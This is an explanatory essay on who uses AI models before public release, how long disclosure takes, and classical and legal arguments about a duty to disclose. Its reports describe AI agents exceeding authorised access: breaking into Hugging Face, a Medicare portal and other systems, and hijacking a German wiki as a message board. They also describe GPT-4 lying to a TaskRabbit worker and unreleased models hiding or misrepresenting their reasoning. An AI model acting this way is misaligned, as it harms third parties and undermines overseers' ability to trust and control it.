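# Early access to powerful AI systems: what insiders and testers owe a public that has not been told

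## Who uses an AI model before the public does, and what do they learn?

Early access to an AI model means using it before the general public can. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, finish training a model weeks or months before they sell it. In the meantime, their own staff, hired testers, some government bodies and a few chosen customers use it. An early-access cohort is a group that a company picks to use a model ahead of others. Some models never get past this stage. An unreleased model is one that a company uses internally but does not offer to the public.

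People with early access learn things that others have reason to want to know. The disclosure lag is the time between insiders learning something and the public, or the people it concerns, hearing of it. A duty to disclose is an obligation to tell others what one knows, and it is called a duty to warn when the information concerns a danger to them. Anyone arguing about either duty has to specify which insiders they mean and what those insiders know, since a company's chief scientist and a tester on a forty-hour contract know different things.

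Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the little information that was public about the practice, and was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. One example is TestGen-LLM, a code-writing system that Meta used only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition, and that the public would not get it for months.

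### GPT-4, from August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 is an old model now, but it is a convenient example because many people who had early access to it have since talked about it.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Its developers then use human ratings to tune it to give useful answers and refuse some requests. OpenAI's staff spent the months after August tuning and testing GPT-4. The card compares GPT-4-early, which had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version that went on sale.

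Also in August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack the model. Developers ask such testers, called red-teamers, to make a model fail or cause harm under test so that its faults come out before release. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI’s red team* in the Financial Times. They were academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers. Each had worked between 10 and 40 hours over several months, and most were paid about $100 an hour. OpenAI used what they found to retrain the model.

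Some future customers also had the model by then. Sal Khan, who founded the free online-learning nonprofit Khan Academy, received it from friends at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, by his account in the Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had told him they wanted a few partners with socially useful products, Gizmodo reported in *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids*. Meanwhile, a new sales team was offering companies the model and engineers to help them build on it, according to *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Bill Gates saw the model in September. That summer he had challenged OpenAI to build one that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, and he had expected to wait two or three years, he wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun*, which SHRM reposted.

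OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public's first capable chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Dozens of people outside the company already had access to the successor to its underlying model, and at least some of them had promised to keep that secret.

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot. The company did not confirm until 14 March that anyone who had used the preview in the past five weeks had been using an early version of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. OpenAI announced the model the same day, four days after running internal attack tests on a version called GPT-4-launch. Subscribers who paid $20 a month got it first, Fortune (2023) reported, and Stripe, Duolingo and Khan Academy were to build it into their products. Khan Academy opened its tutor, Khanmigo, to a limited number of people and put others on a waiting list, according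 to OpenAI. GPT-4's rollout resembled a staged release, in which a model becomes available to successively larger groups, with checks between the stages.

The whole process took about seven months. The time has varied for later models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

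### The five groups

Employees see the most, but not everything. Five people told the broadcaster NDTV that staff with access to OpenAI's code could read technical details of many projects besides their own, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned for Years of Security Gaps*, a UA.News article relaying NDTV's report. OpenAI responded that it stores its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls.

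Employees usually keep quiet because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep specified information secret. How much an NDA may cover is disputed. US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman after whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements were "illegally restrictive". In October 2026, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who its spokesperson said had "mishandled sensitive information", according to the Common Dreams article *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

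Contracted red-teamers and evaluators see less of a model, and what they see is often unrepresentative. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested several early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources, but could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version. The number of testers has grown since then. For GPT-4o, in 2024, more than 100 red-teamers worked on snapshots from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.

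Early testers may have to keep even the existence of a testing programme secret. Rachel Freedman says she signed an NDA to that effect when she had access to GPT-4 before its release, in a group she remembers as five to ten researchers. She says OpenAI has since released her from it. Her account comes from a forum comment, under *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, and she acknowledges that she has no proof beyond her word.

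An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first trial. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, but the terms limit what they can publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

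GPT-4 was released before governments set up the institutes that now test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for national-security risks before deployment, under voluntary agreements with the companies, as Delaney and Acharya describe. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before deployment.

Partner companies mostly use the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. They prepare a product for launch day and report to the developer on how the model performs in real use. Khan's team noticed that early GPT-4 kept making maths errors and told OpenAI, whose engineers traced the fault to bad labels in the training data and fixed it.

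Invited reviewers and creators get a model, or a demonstration of one, so they can later show other people what it does. They usually agree to an embargo, a period during which they don't publish what they know. The closest example for GPT-4 is Gates, who saw the model in September 2022 and published his essay in March 2023.

Few of the contracts are public, so the third column below gives typical terms, and any one agreement may differ.

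| Group | What it sees | What it promises to keep secret | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Successive versions, code, test results, launch plans, within internal limits | Most confidential company information | Pay, a tool for their own work, often company shares |
| Red-teamers and evaluators | Snapshots, some with few safeguards; embedded evaluators also see training data and monitoring | Test details; in one GPT-4 programme, its existence | Fees, research material, some influence on the release |
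| Government testers | Models before release, for national-security tests | Company secrets that come with the tests | Time to prepare |
| Partner companies | The model through an API, sometimes with the developer's engineers | The model and the launch plan until the announcement | A head start on a product |
| Invited reviewers and creators | A demonstration or a late version | What they saw, until the embargo ends | An early story for their audience |

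The same person can be both a customer and a tester. Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a video-editing company that had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year when it joined a special customer programme in early 2022. He later joined the GPT-4 red team, as he recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

### Why insiders may have a version with fewer safeguards

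Early users get a model with fewer safeguards largely because developers add and adjust them until shortly before release. Testers also need a version with fewer safeguards. When deliberately probed, GPT-4-early produced hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and material useful for planning attacks, most of which GPT-4-launch refused to produce. Someone who tested only the launch version would learn how well the refusals worked, but not much about what a user could get by evading them.

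Some versions of a model are "helpful-only", meaning they are designed to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues explain that companies experiment with these versions in their research and keep them from the public to prevent misuse. Internal safeguards could stay weak even on a finished model, they add, because safeguards often reduce a model's capability and because a company risks less damage to its reputation when the users are its own staff. Internal systems might also have permissions that no customer's version has, such as changing the company's own code or running jobs on its computers. They acknowledge that this last point is speculative; in 2025 they found no public evidence of what permissions companies gave.

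An early version can also be weaker than the final one. OpenAI reported that the final GPT-4 could handle longer inputs and solved problems better than the versions ARC had tested. It said ARC would need to repeat its work on the final model before anyone could judge the risk reliably. Lauren Kahn, who tested GPT-4 for its use in cyberattacks on military systems, told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer over the months. A tester's findings from September could therefore understate or overstate the model's risks by March.

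### Five kinds of early knowledge

At a minimum, an insider knows that a model exists. That fact matters to rival developers, who set their own pace by it, to officials, who cannot ask questions about a system they have never heard of, and to thieves. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues mostly for more openness in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, but concedes that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection.

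Knowing what a model can do matters most to people who would have to prepare for it. At a conference covered by Fortune (2023), Khan recalled his team's reaction during their first weekend with GPT-4: "This could be used to cheat". Teachers would have found that useful to hear. METR gives the example of image models that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who do not know that such models exist are easier to fool because they have less reason to distrust a suspicious picture.

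Findings about a model's capabilities are also the most likely to create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the GPT-4 red team, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it found a place to make the compound. Chemical suppliers who knew this could check orders more carefully, but a detailed account of his method would also help someone who wanted to poison people.

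Information about how a model misbehaves matters mainly to its users and to companies building on it. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, a fault that an English-speaking customer would never notice. Software security has a settled practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. METR compares the disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities to this practice and argues that responsible disclosure need not mean announcing them immediately.

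An incident, unlike a fault, has already happened to someone. In July 2026, according to Common Dreams, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. The outsiders with the most use for that knowledge were Hugging Face and its users, who could look for damage and change passwords. A much smaller episode from ARC's tests of GPT-4 is a borderline case. The model claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. This was a test result for ARC, but it also involved a worker who did not know they were dealing with an unreleased model.

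People with early access may also learn the release date. Competitors plan around it, as do businesses that will depend on the model and anyone who has a weakness to fix before the model is released. OpenAI considered timing important enough to recruit expert forecasters before it launched GPT-4. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would help slow the race between developers. For investors, an unannounced launch date may be material non-public information, which is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade.

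### Knowing about a model and being able to use it

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. In the autumn of 2022, Khan knew that GPT-4 could do a pupil's homework before ordinary head teachers knew the model existed.

An access asymmetry exists when one party can use a tool that another cannot, even if both know about it. The day after GPT-4 launched, anyone who followed the news had heard of it, but only people who paid $20 a month could use it in ChatGPT. Trusted access programmes openly create the same kind of gap by giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. A recent example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen organisations.

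Access to a model and information about it do not always go together. People who tried the Bing preview in February 2023 were using GPT-4 without confirmation of what it was, though GeekWire noted that many had guessed. When a developer publishes a system card, it gives people information about a model but not access to it, and it decides what to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described many of the red team's findings in some detail. Fortune reported that critics still complained on launch day that the company had withheld basic technical facts such as the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model.

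## How long does the public wait to be told?

In the best-documented cases of 2026, the public waited about six weeks to learn that a more capable unreleased AI model existed, and about three months to learn that an unreleased AI system had done something it should not have, such as entering a computer system without authorisation.

### The wait for a new model

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, base their six-week figure on this gap and rightly call it a minimum. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before it let staff at large use it, so a smaller group must have had it earlier.

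Project Glasswing's outside launch partners also had access to Mythos weeks before the 7 April announcement, according to *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than its predecessors, and it did so on 7 April. The post objects that this obligation arguably began when the launch partners got the model, because they could spread harm across most of the internet. Anthropic had not defined public release, so the policy can be read either way.

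Ordinary customers waited longer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after its staff got Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 also passes cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the public was still waiting for access in the field that made Mythos Preview famous.

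Comparable figures for other models are mostly minimums. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Maheshwari and colleagues found only that METR had access for three weeks beforehand. They acknowledge that OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. They also say that internal-only periods have shortened since GPT-4, for which they count roughly six months. The evidence for this is weak because it compares OpenAI's full period of internal use for GPT-4 with only the time METR had access to GPT-5.

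OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have had a longer lead than Mythos Preview. In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI was testing what it called an "even more capable pre-release model" alongside its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. If the July model was Astra, which OpenAI did not say at the time, the lead was nearly eight weeks. The public knew Astra's name before the launch. OpenAI had published ten mathematical results from the model and said it planned to release it, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

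Companies sometimes describe an internal model when no launch is planned. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI stopped staff from using it, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access. Outsiders could read about these events only after access had been restored.

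### What a lead of six weeks is worth

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace holds, insiders with a lead of L months have models that can do tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the public's models can.

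If the length of job a model can do doubles every four months, a lead of six weeks (about 1.4 months) multiplies that length by 2^0.35, or about 1.3, and a lead of six months multiplies it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Suppose the best public model can do a job that takes a person ten hours. Insiders six weeks ahead would have a model that can do a 13-hour job, and insiders six months ahead would have one that can do a 28-hour job.

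The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table below applies three doubling times to the leads above. The GPT-4 row shows how much progress a lead of that length would represent at each pace, not how much it represented in 2023.

| Lead | Example | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
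|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | GPT-5, from METR's access to release | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 weeks | Mythos Preview, from staff access to announcement | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 15 weeks | From staff access to Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | GPT-4, from internal use to release | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

This is a big simplification, because the formula describes a smooth average but models arrive in jumps. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, so 1.3 probably understates how far ahead of Anthropic's customers its staff were that March. On the other hand, the public can use any company's best model, so a developer that is six weeks ahead of its own last product may not be six weeks ahead of everything on sale.

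Task length is also a poor guide to danger. A model that can do tasks 30 per cent longer might be no better at finding security flaws, or it might be able to find them for the first time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, an ability that a 30 per cent increase in task length would not have predicted.

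The formula also leaves out what insiders do with their lead. Developers use their models to help build the next ones. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that a company may become reluctant to sell a model that speeds up its research, because its competitors would get the same help. The lead would then keep growing while the model was withheld, and L would have no final value if the model never went on sale.

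### Models that may never be released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the plan after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), a Reuters article relaying a Wall Street Journal report.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from another unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from the manuscripts about what the model can do at its best, but much less about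 how often it fails or what it can do outside mathematics.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the article, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading accounts of it.

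Some of Mills's sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The report relies on more than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates", which is a lot of sources for a news story, but it names none of them. Readers cannot tell how many had seen the test results and how many had only heard about them from colleagues. The one researcher Mills quotes at any length predicts that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, but does not describe an existing model. The report also doesn't give test scores or say how long the companies have had the models, so it is better evidence that a large gap exists than of how large it is.

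Part of it is easier to check. Mills cites an Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased research version of Claude. The Center for AI Safety also reported that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, which suggests that worries about the pace of development extend well beyond two dozen people. The letter did not confirm anything about particular models, though.

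Both companies replied to Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

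Neither reply disputes that the models exist or that employees are worried. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the report contained no response from executives to the more specific allegation that they would put profits before safety. It also collected reactions from American politicians. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

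### The wait to hear of an incident

By then, real incidents had supported Anthropic's point that an internal model can still do harm. The table covers four from 2026. In each, the developer itself was running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers largely unsupervised.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
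|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches (three organisations) | From April | Late July | No date reported | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| German wiki | Late May to June | Weeks before publication, or months by one account | A moderator was deleting pages in June; no notice from OpenAI reported | 4 September | Two outside researchers and Reuters |
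| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September in Australia | The Australian government, after OpenAI's notice |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July for the attack; days later for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |

The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face within days because Hugging Face detected it and announced it. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, about four days after the announcement, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In the other three cases, the public waited close to three months or longer.

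Hugging Face's announcement led to two of the other disclosures. After OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic searched its records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from test environments it had believed were sealed. It disclosed this on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Almost all of the delay between the break-ins and the disclosure came before Anthropic knew about them, and it published within about ten days of starting its search.

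The delay still affected what Anthropic told its customers. In its June system card, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low. At least one of the breaches had already happened by then, so the rating was based on an incomplete record, though neither Anthropic nor anyone relying on the rating knew that. In the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures".

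#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Medicare incident through its own review, which it began after Hugging Face. Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

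Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the dates as 18 June and 10 September. The gap is 83 days, not 84, because the first date is in American time and the second is in Australian time.

The Australian public learned of the access on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know what had happened for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. The government was largely responsible for the final 14 days of delay.

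Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and did not confirm the flaw and take the portal offline until 15 September. On 18 September, the day before the prime minister's office heard about the flaw, ministerial staff were worried that OpenAI might go public first. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, said that day that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally keeps a flaw quiet until someone has fixed it, but the portal had already been offline for three days when McDonald said this.

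Albanese told Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* recounts that he also objected to OpenAI giving notice through a public mailbox. The mailbox is meant for reports of security flaws, and OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI was reporting its own agent's conduct, and its team in Australia could have telephoned.

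OpenAI said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the impact was relatively minor. The review covered billions of agent runs, which helps explain why OpenAI took so long to find the incident, but not why 29 days passed between the internal record and the email.

By 18 September OpenAI was promising to report incidents publicly within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, nearly two weeks before anyone in Australia heard from the company. The delay did not break the promise, which OpenAI made afterwards. The promise also lets OpenAI decide when an incident is "ready". Some laws now set reporting deadlines that are meant to limit this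 discretion.

#### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, in May and June, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents had turned parts of the site into a message board. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) points out that they found them by searching the open web. The findings came out on 4 September.

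OpenAI officials had already known about the incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Nolan (2026) also described weeks of silence in the Fortune article *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. A month later, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the company had reportedly known for months. These reports give no exact date, so this delay can't be divided as precisely as the Medicare one.

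OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, since both Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why OpenAI had not disclosed an incident it already knew about. It could have published a separate notice without the researchers' findings. Reuters also reported that some employees had wanted to investigate closely and had met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

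The next day OpenAI changed its tone, acknowledging the incident on X and saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation over what to publish and when, but it is a weaker reason for not contacting the people who ran the wiki, one of whom had been clearing up after the agents in June.

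The timing mattered to customers too. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra the day before the researchers published and was advertising it as the most intelligent and aligned model in the world. There is no evidence that Astra edited the wiki, but a company deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents with its systems would have wanted to know what other OpenAI agents had done that spring.

Four incidents are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not a random sample. They exclude incidents that are still secret, some of which may have the longest delays. There were certainly more than four. Nolan reported that in the same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One of those alerts concerned a second incident involving the Australian government.

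## When does knowing more create a duty to tell?

Much of the philosophical writing on this question is about trade, where one party often knows something the other does not. Other writing, mostly in law and professional ethics, is about danger. Both may apply to people with early access to AI models, since someone could lose money by not knowing a release date or be injured by a fault they weren't told about.

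### The grain merchant at Rhodes

The Roman statesman Cicero set out the classic case in 44 BC, in the third book of *De Officiis* (On Duties). Rhodes is short of food, and food prices are very high. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a cargo of grain, having seen other grain ships heading for Rhodes on the way. Cicero asks whether he may sell at the famine price without mentioning them.

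Cicero gives the arguments of two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes would let the merchant keep quiet. He argues that a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. In his view, the merchant wrongs nobody because he charges no more than his competitors. Diogenes also distinguishes concealing something from not revealing it. While they argue, he is not telling Antipater about the nature of the gods, which would be more useful to know than the price of wheat, but he is not hiding it either.

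Antipater replies that people are born with a duty to serve the community and should treat its interest as their own. Someone who accepts this cannot hide from hungry people that food is on its way. Diogenes asks whether this duty abolishes private property, in which case people should give everything away rather than sell it. In *Diogenes of Babylon*, Obbink describes the exchange as a debate about the nature and justification of private property. On that reading, the main question is whether the merchant owns what he knows in the way he owns his grain.

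Diogenes and Antipater also disagree about a man who sells a house without revealing what only he knows, that it is full of vermin and likely to collapse. Diogenes says that nobody forced the buyer to buy, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce an unhealthy house. Antipater thinks the seller's silence is worse than refusing to show a traveller the way, because the seller deliberately leads the buyer astray.

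Cicero decides against silence in both cases. He writes that a person conceals something when, for his own profit, he tries to keep others from finding out what it is in their interest to know, though silence alone is not concealment. He cites a Roman ruling in support. The augurs, priests who looked for omens in the sky, had ordered Claudius Centumalus to pull down part of his house because it blocked their view. He sold the house without telling the buyer, and the judge made him pay for the buyer's loss. Cicero evidently thinks buyers have the same duty, since he agrees with Antipater that a man buying gold from someone who thinks it is brass should tell the seller.

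Cicero's definition of concealment does not quite fit his verdict on the merchant. The merchant doesn't volunteer the news, but he makes no effort to keep the Rhodians ignorant, so his silence counts as concealment only because of his motive. Many testers may gain nothing by keeping quiet, and it is also unclear what Cicero would say about them.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argues that a merchant selling wheat need not tell buyers that other merchants are coming with more. *Whether the seller is bound to state the defects of the thing*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, starts from the rule that nobody may expose another person to danger or loss. A seller does this if he passes off a lame horse as a fast one, or poisonous food as wholesome, so he must disclose hidden defects and owes compensation if he doesn't. He need not mention an obvious defect, such as a horse's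 missing eye, as long as the price allows for it. The merchant's wheat has no defect, and although it will be worth less later, he sells it for what people are offering now. Aquinas says that telling them about the other merchants would be "exceedingly virtuous", but that justice does not require it.

Aquinas's version of the story leaves out the famine and mentions only a place where wheat fetches a high price. The famine matters because Aquinas accepts that people sometimes owe each other help, for example when only one person can give it. In Cicero's story, the merchant may be the only person who can tell the Rhodians about the ships. If some Rhodians were going hungry because they couldn't afford his price, Aquinas's exception might oblige the merchant to tell them.

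### An early buyer in New Orleans

In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court considered a buyer who had early news. In February 1815, people in New Orleans did not yet know that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Hector Organ had been bargaining with Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co., over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco priced at about $7,500. On Saturday night, three men brought news of the peace from the British fleet, and on Sunday morning the brother of one of them told Organ. The brother had a one-third share in the profits of the purchase.

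Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise, and Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ kept silent, according to the lawyer for Laidlaw & Co., and the two men closed the deal. A handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock. Tobacco rose by 30 to 50 per cent, adding between $2,300 and $3,800 to the value of Organ's purchase.

Laidlaw & Co. took the tobacco back, Organ sued, and the trial judge told the jury to find for him. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Organ had no duty to volunteer the news. He wrote that it would be hard to limit such a duty "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither party could say or do anything that tended to deceive the other. The court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because a jury might think Organ had done this by keeping silent when asked.

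Organ's lawyer argued that morality demands more than the law does, and that his client had only got up earlier and been more diligent. The other side's lawyer replied that the messengers from the fleet had monopolised the news. That reply is stronger in the case of early access, because outsiders usually cannot learn about an unreleased model through diligence when the people who know about it have signed NDAs. Marshall's reason for allowing silence, that both parties could have found out, is therefore much weaker there.

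His warning about imposing on the other party survives in the modern rule against half-truths, which Langevoort (2025) treats as the best example of a limit on the freedom to stay silent. Under American securities law, someone who makes a statement must not omit material facts if leaving them out would make the statement misleading. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be free to say nothing about its next model, but it would be less free once it had told a customer that its current model would be its best for the foreseeable future.

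The published report of the case includes a long passage on the Rhodes merchant by the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier. According to Pothier, most writers on natural law thought Cicero's verdict unreasonable. They saw the merchant's profit as a reward for arriving first and risking his cargo. They also pointed out that nobody had accused the biblical Joseph of injustice for buying up Egypt's corn without warning the Egyptians of the coming famine.

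Pothier himself was uneasy about letting merchants stay silent, because a merchant who takes 100 livres for a cask that he knows will fetch 20 in two days cannot seriously believe he is giving equal value. Pothier would call silence morally wrong, though not grounds for a lawsuit, when the price is certain to fall sharply and soon. This middle position is useful because it doesn't require merchants to share every guess about the market.

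### Information that someone paid for

In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, Kronman (1978) argues on economic grounds that the law should let people keep quiet about information they acquired through deliberate investment, meaning money or effort they would not have spent without the prospect of learning it. If they had to give the information away, they could not profit from it and would stop paying to find it. An oil company, for example, would not survey farmland if it then had to tell the farmer what was under his fields before making an offer.

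Some people acquire information casually, as when a bus passenger overhears a remark. People will go on overhearing things whether or not they can profit from them, so the law can require disclosure without reducing the supply of information. This helps to explain why a house seller, who learned about termites just by living there, may have to reveal them, while an oil company may keep its survey secret.

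Organ seems to have been lucky rather than diligent. Kronman argues that courts should protect him anyway. Investigating how each trader learned something is expensive, so he would have courts set one rule for each type of information, and merchants generally do invest in market news. That is sensible for judges, but someone deciding what to do in a particular case usually knows how they found out.

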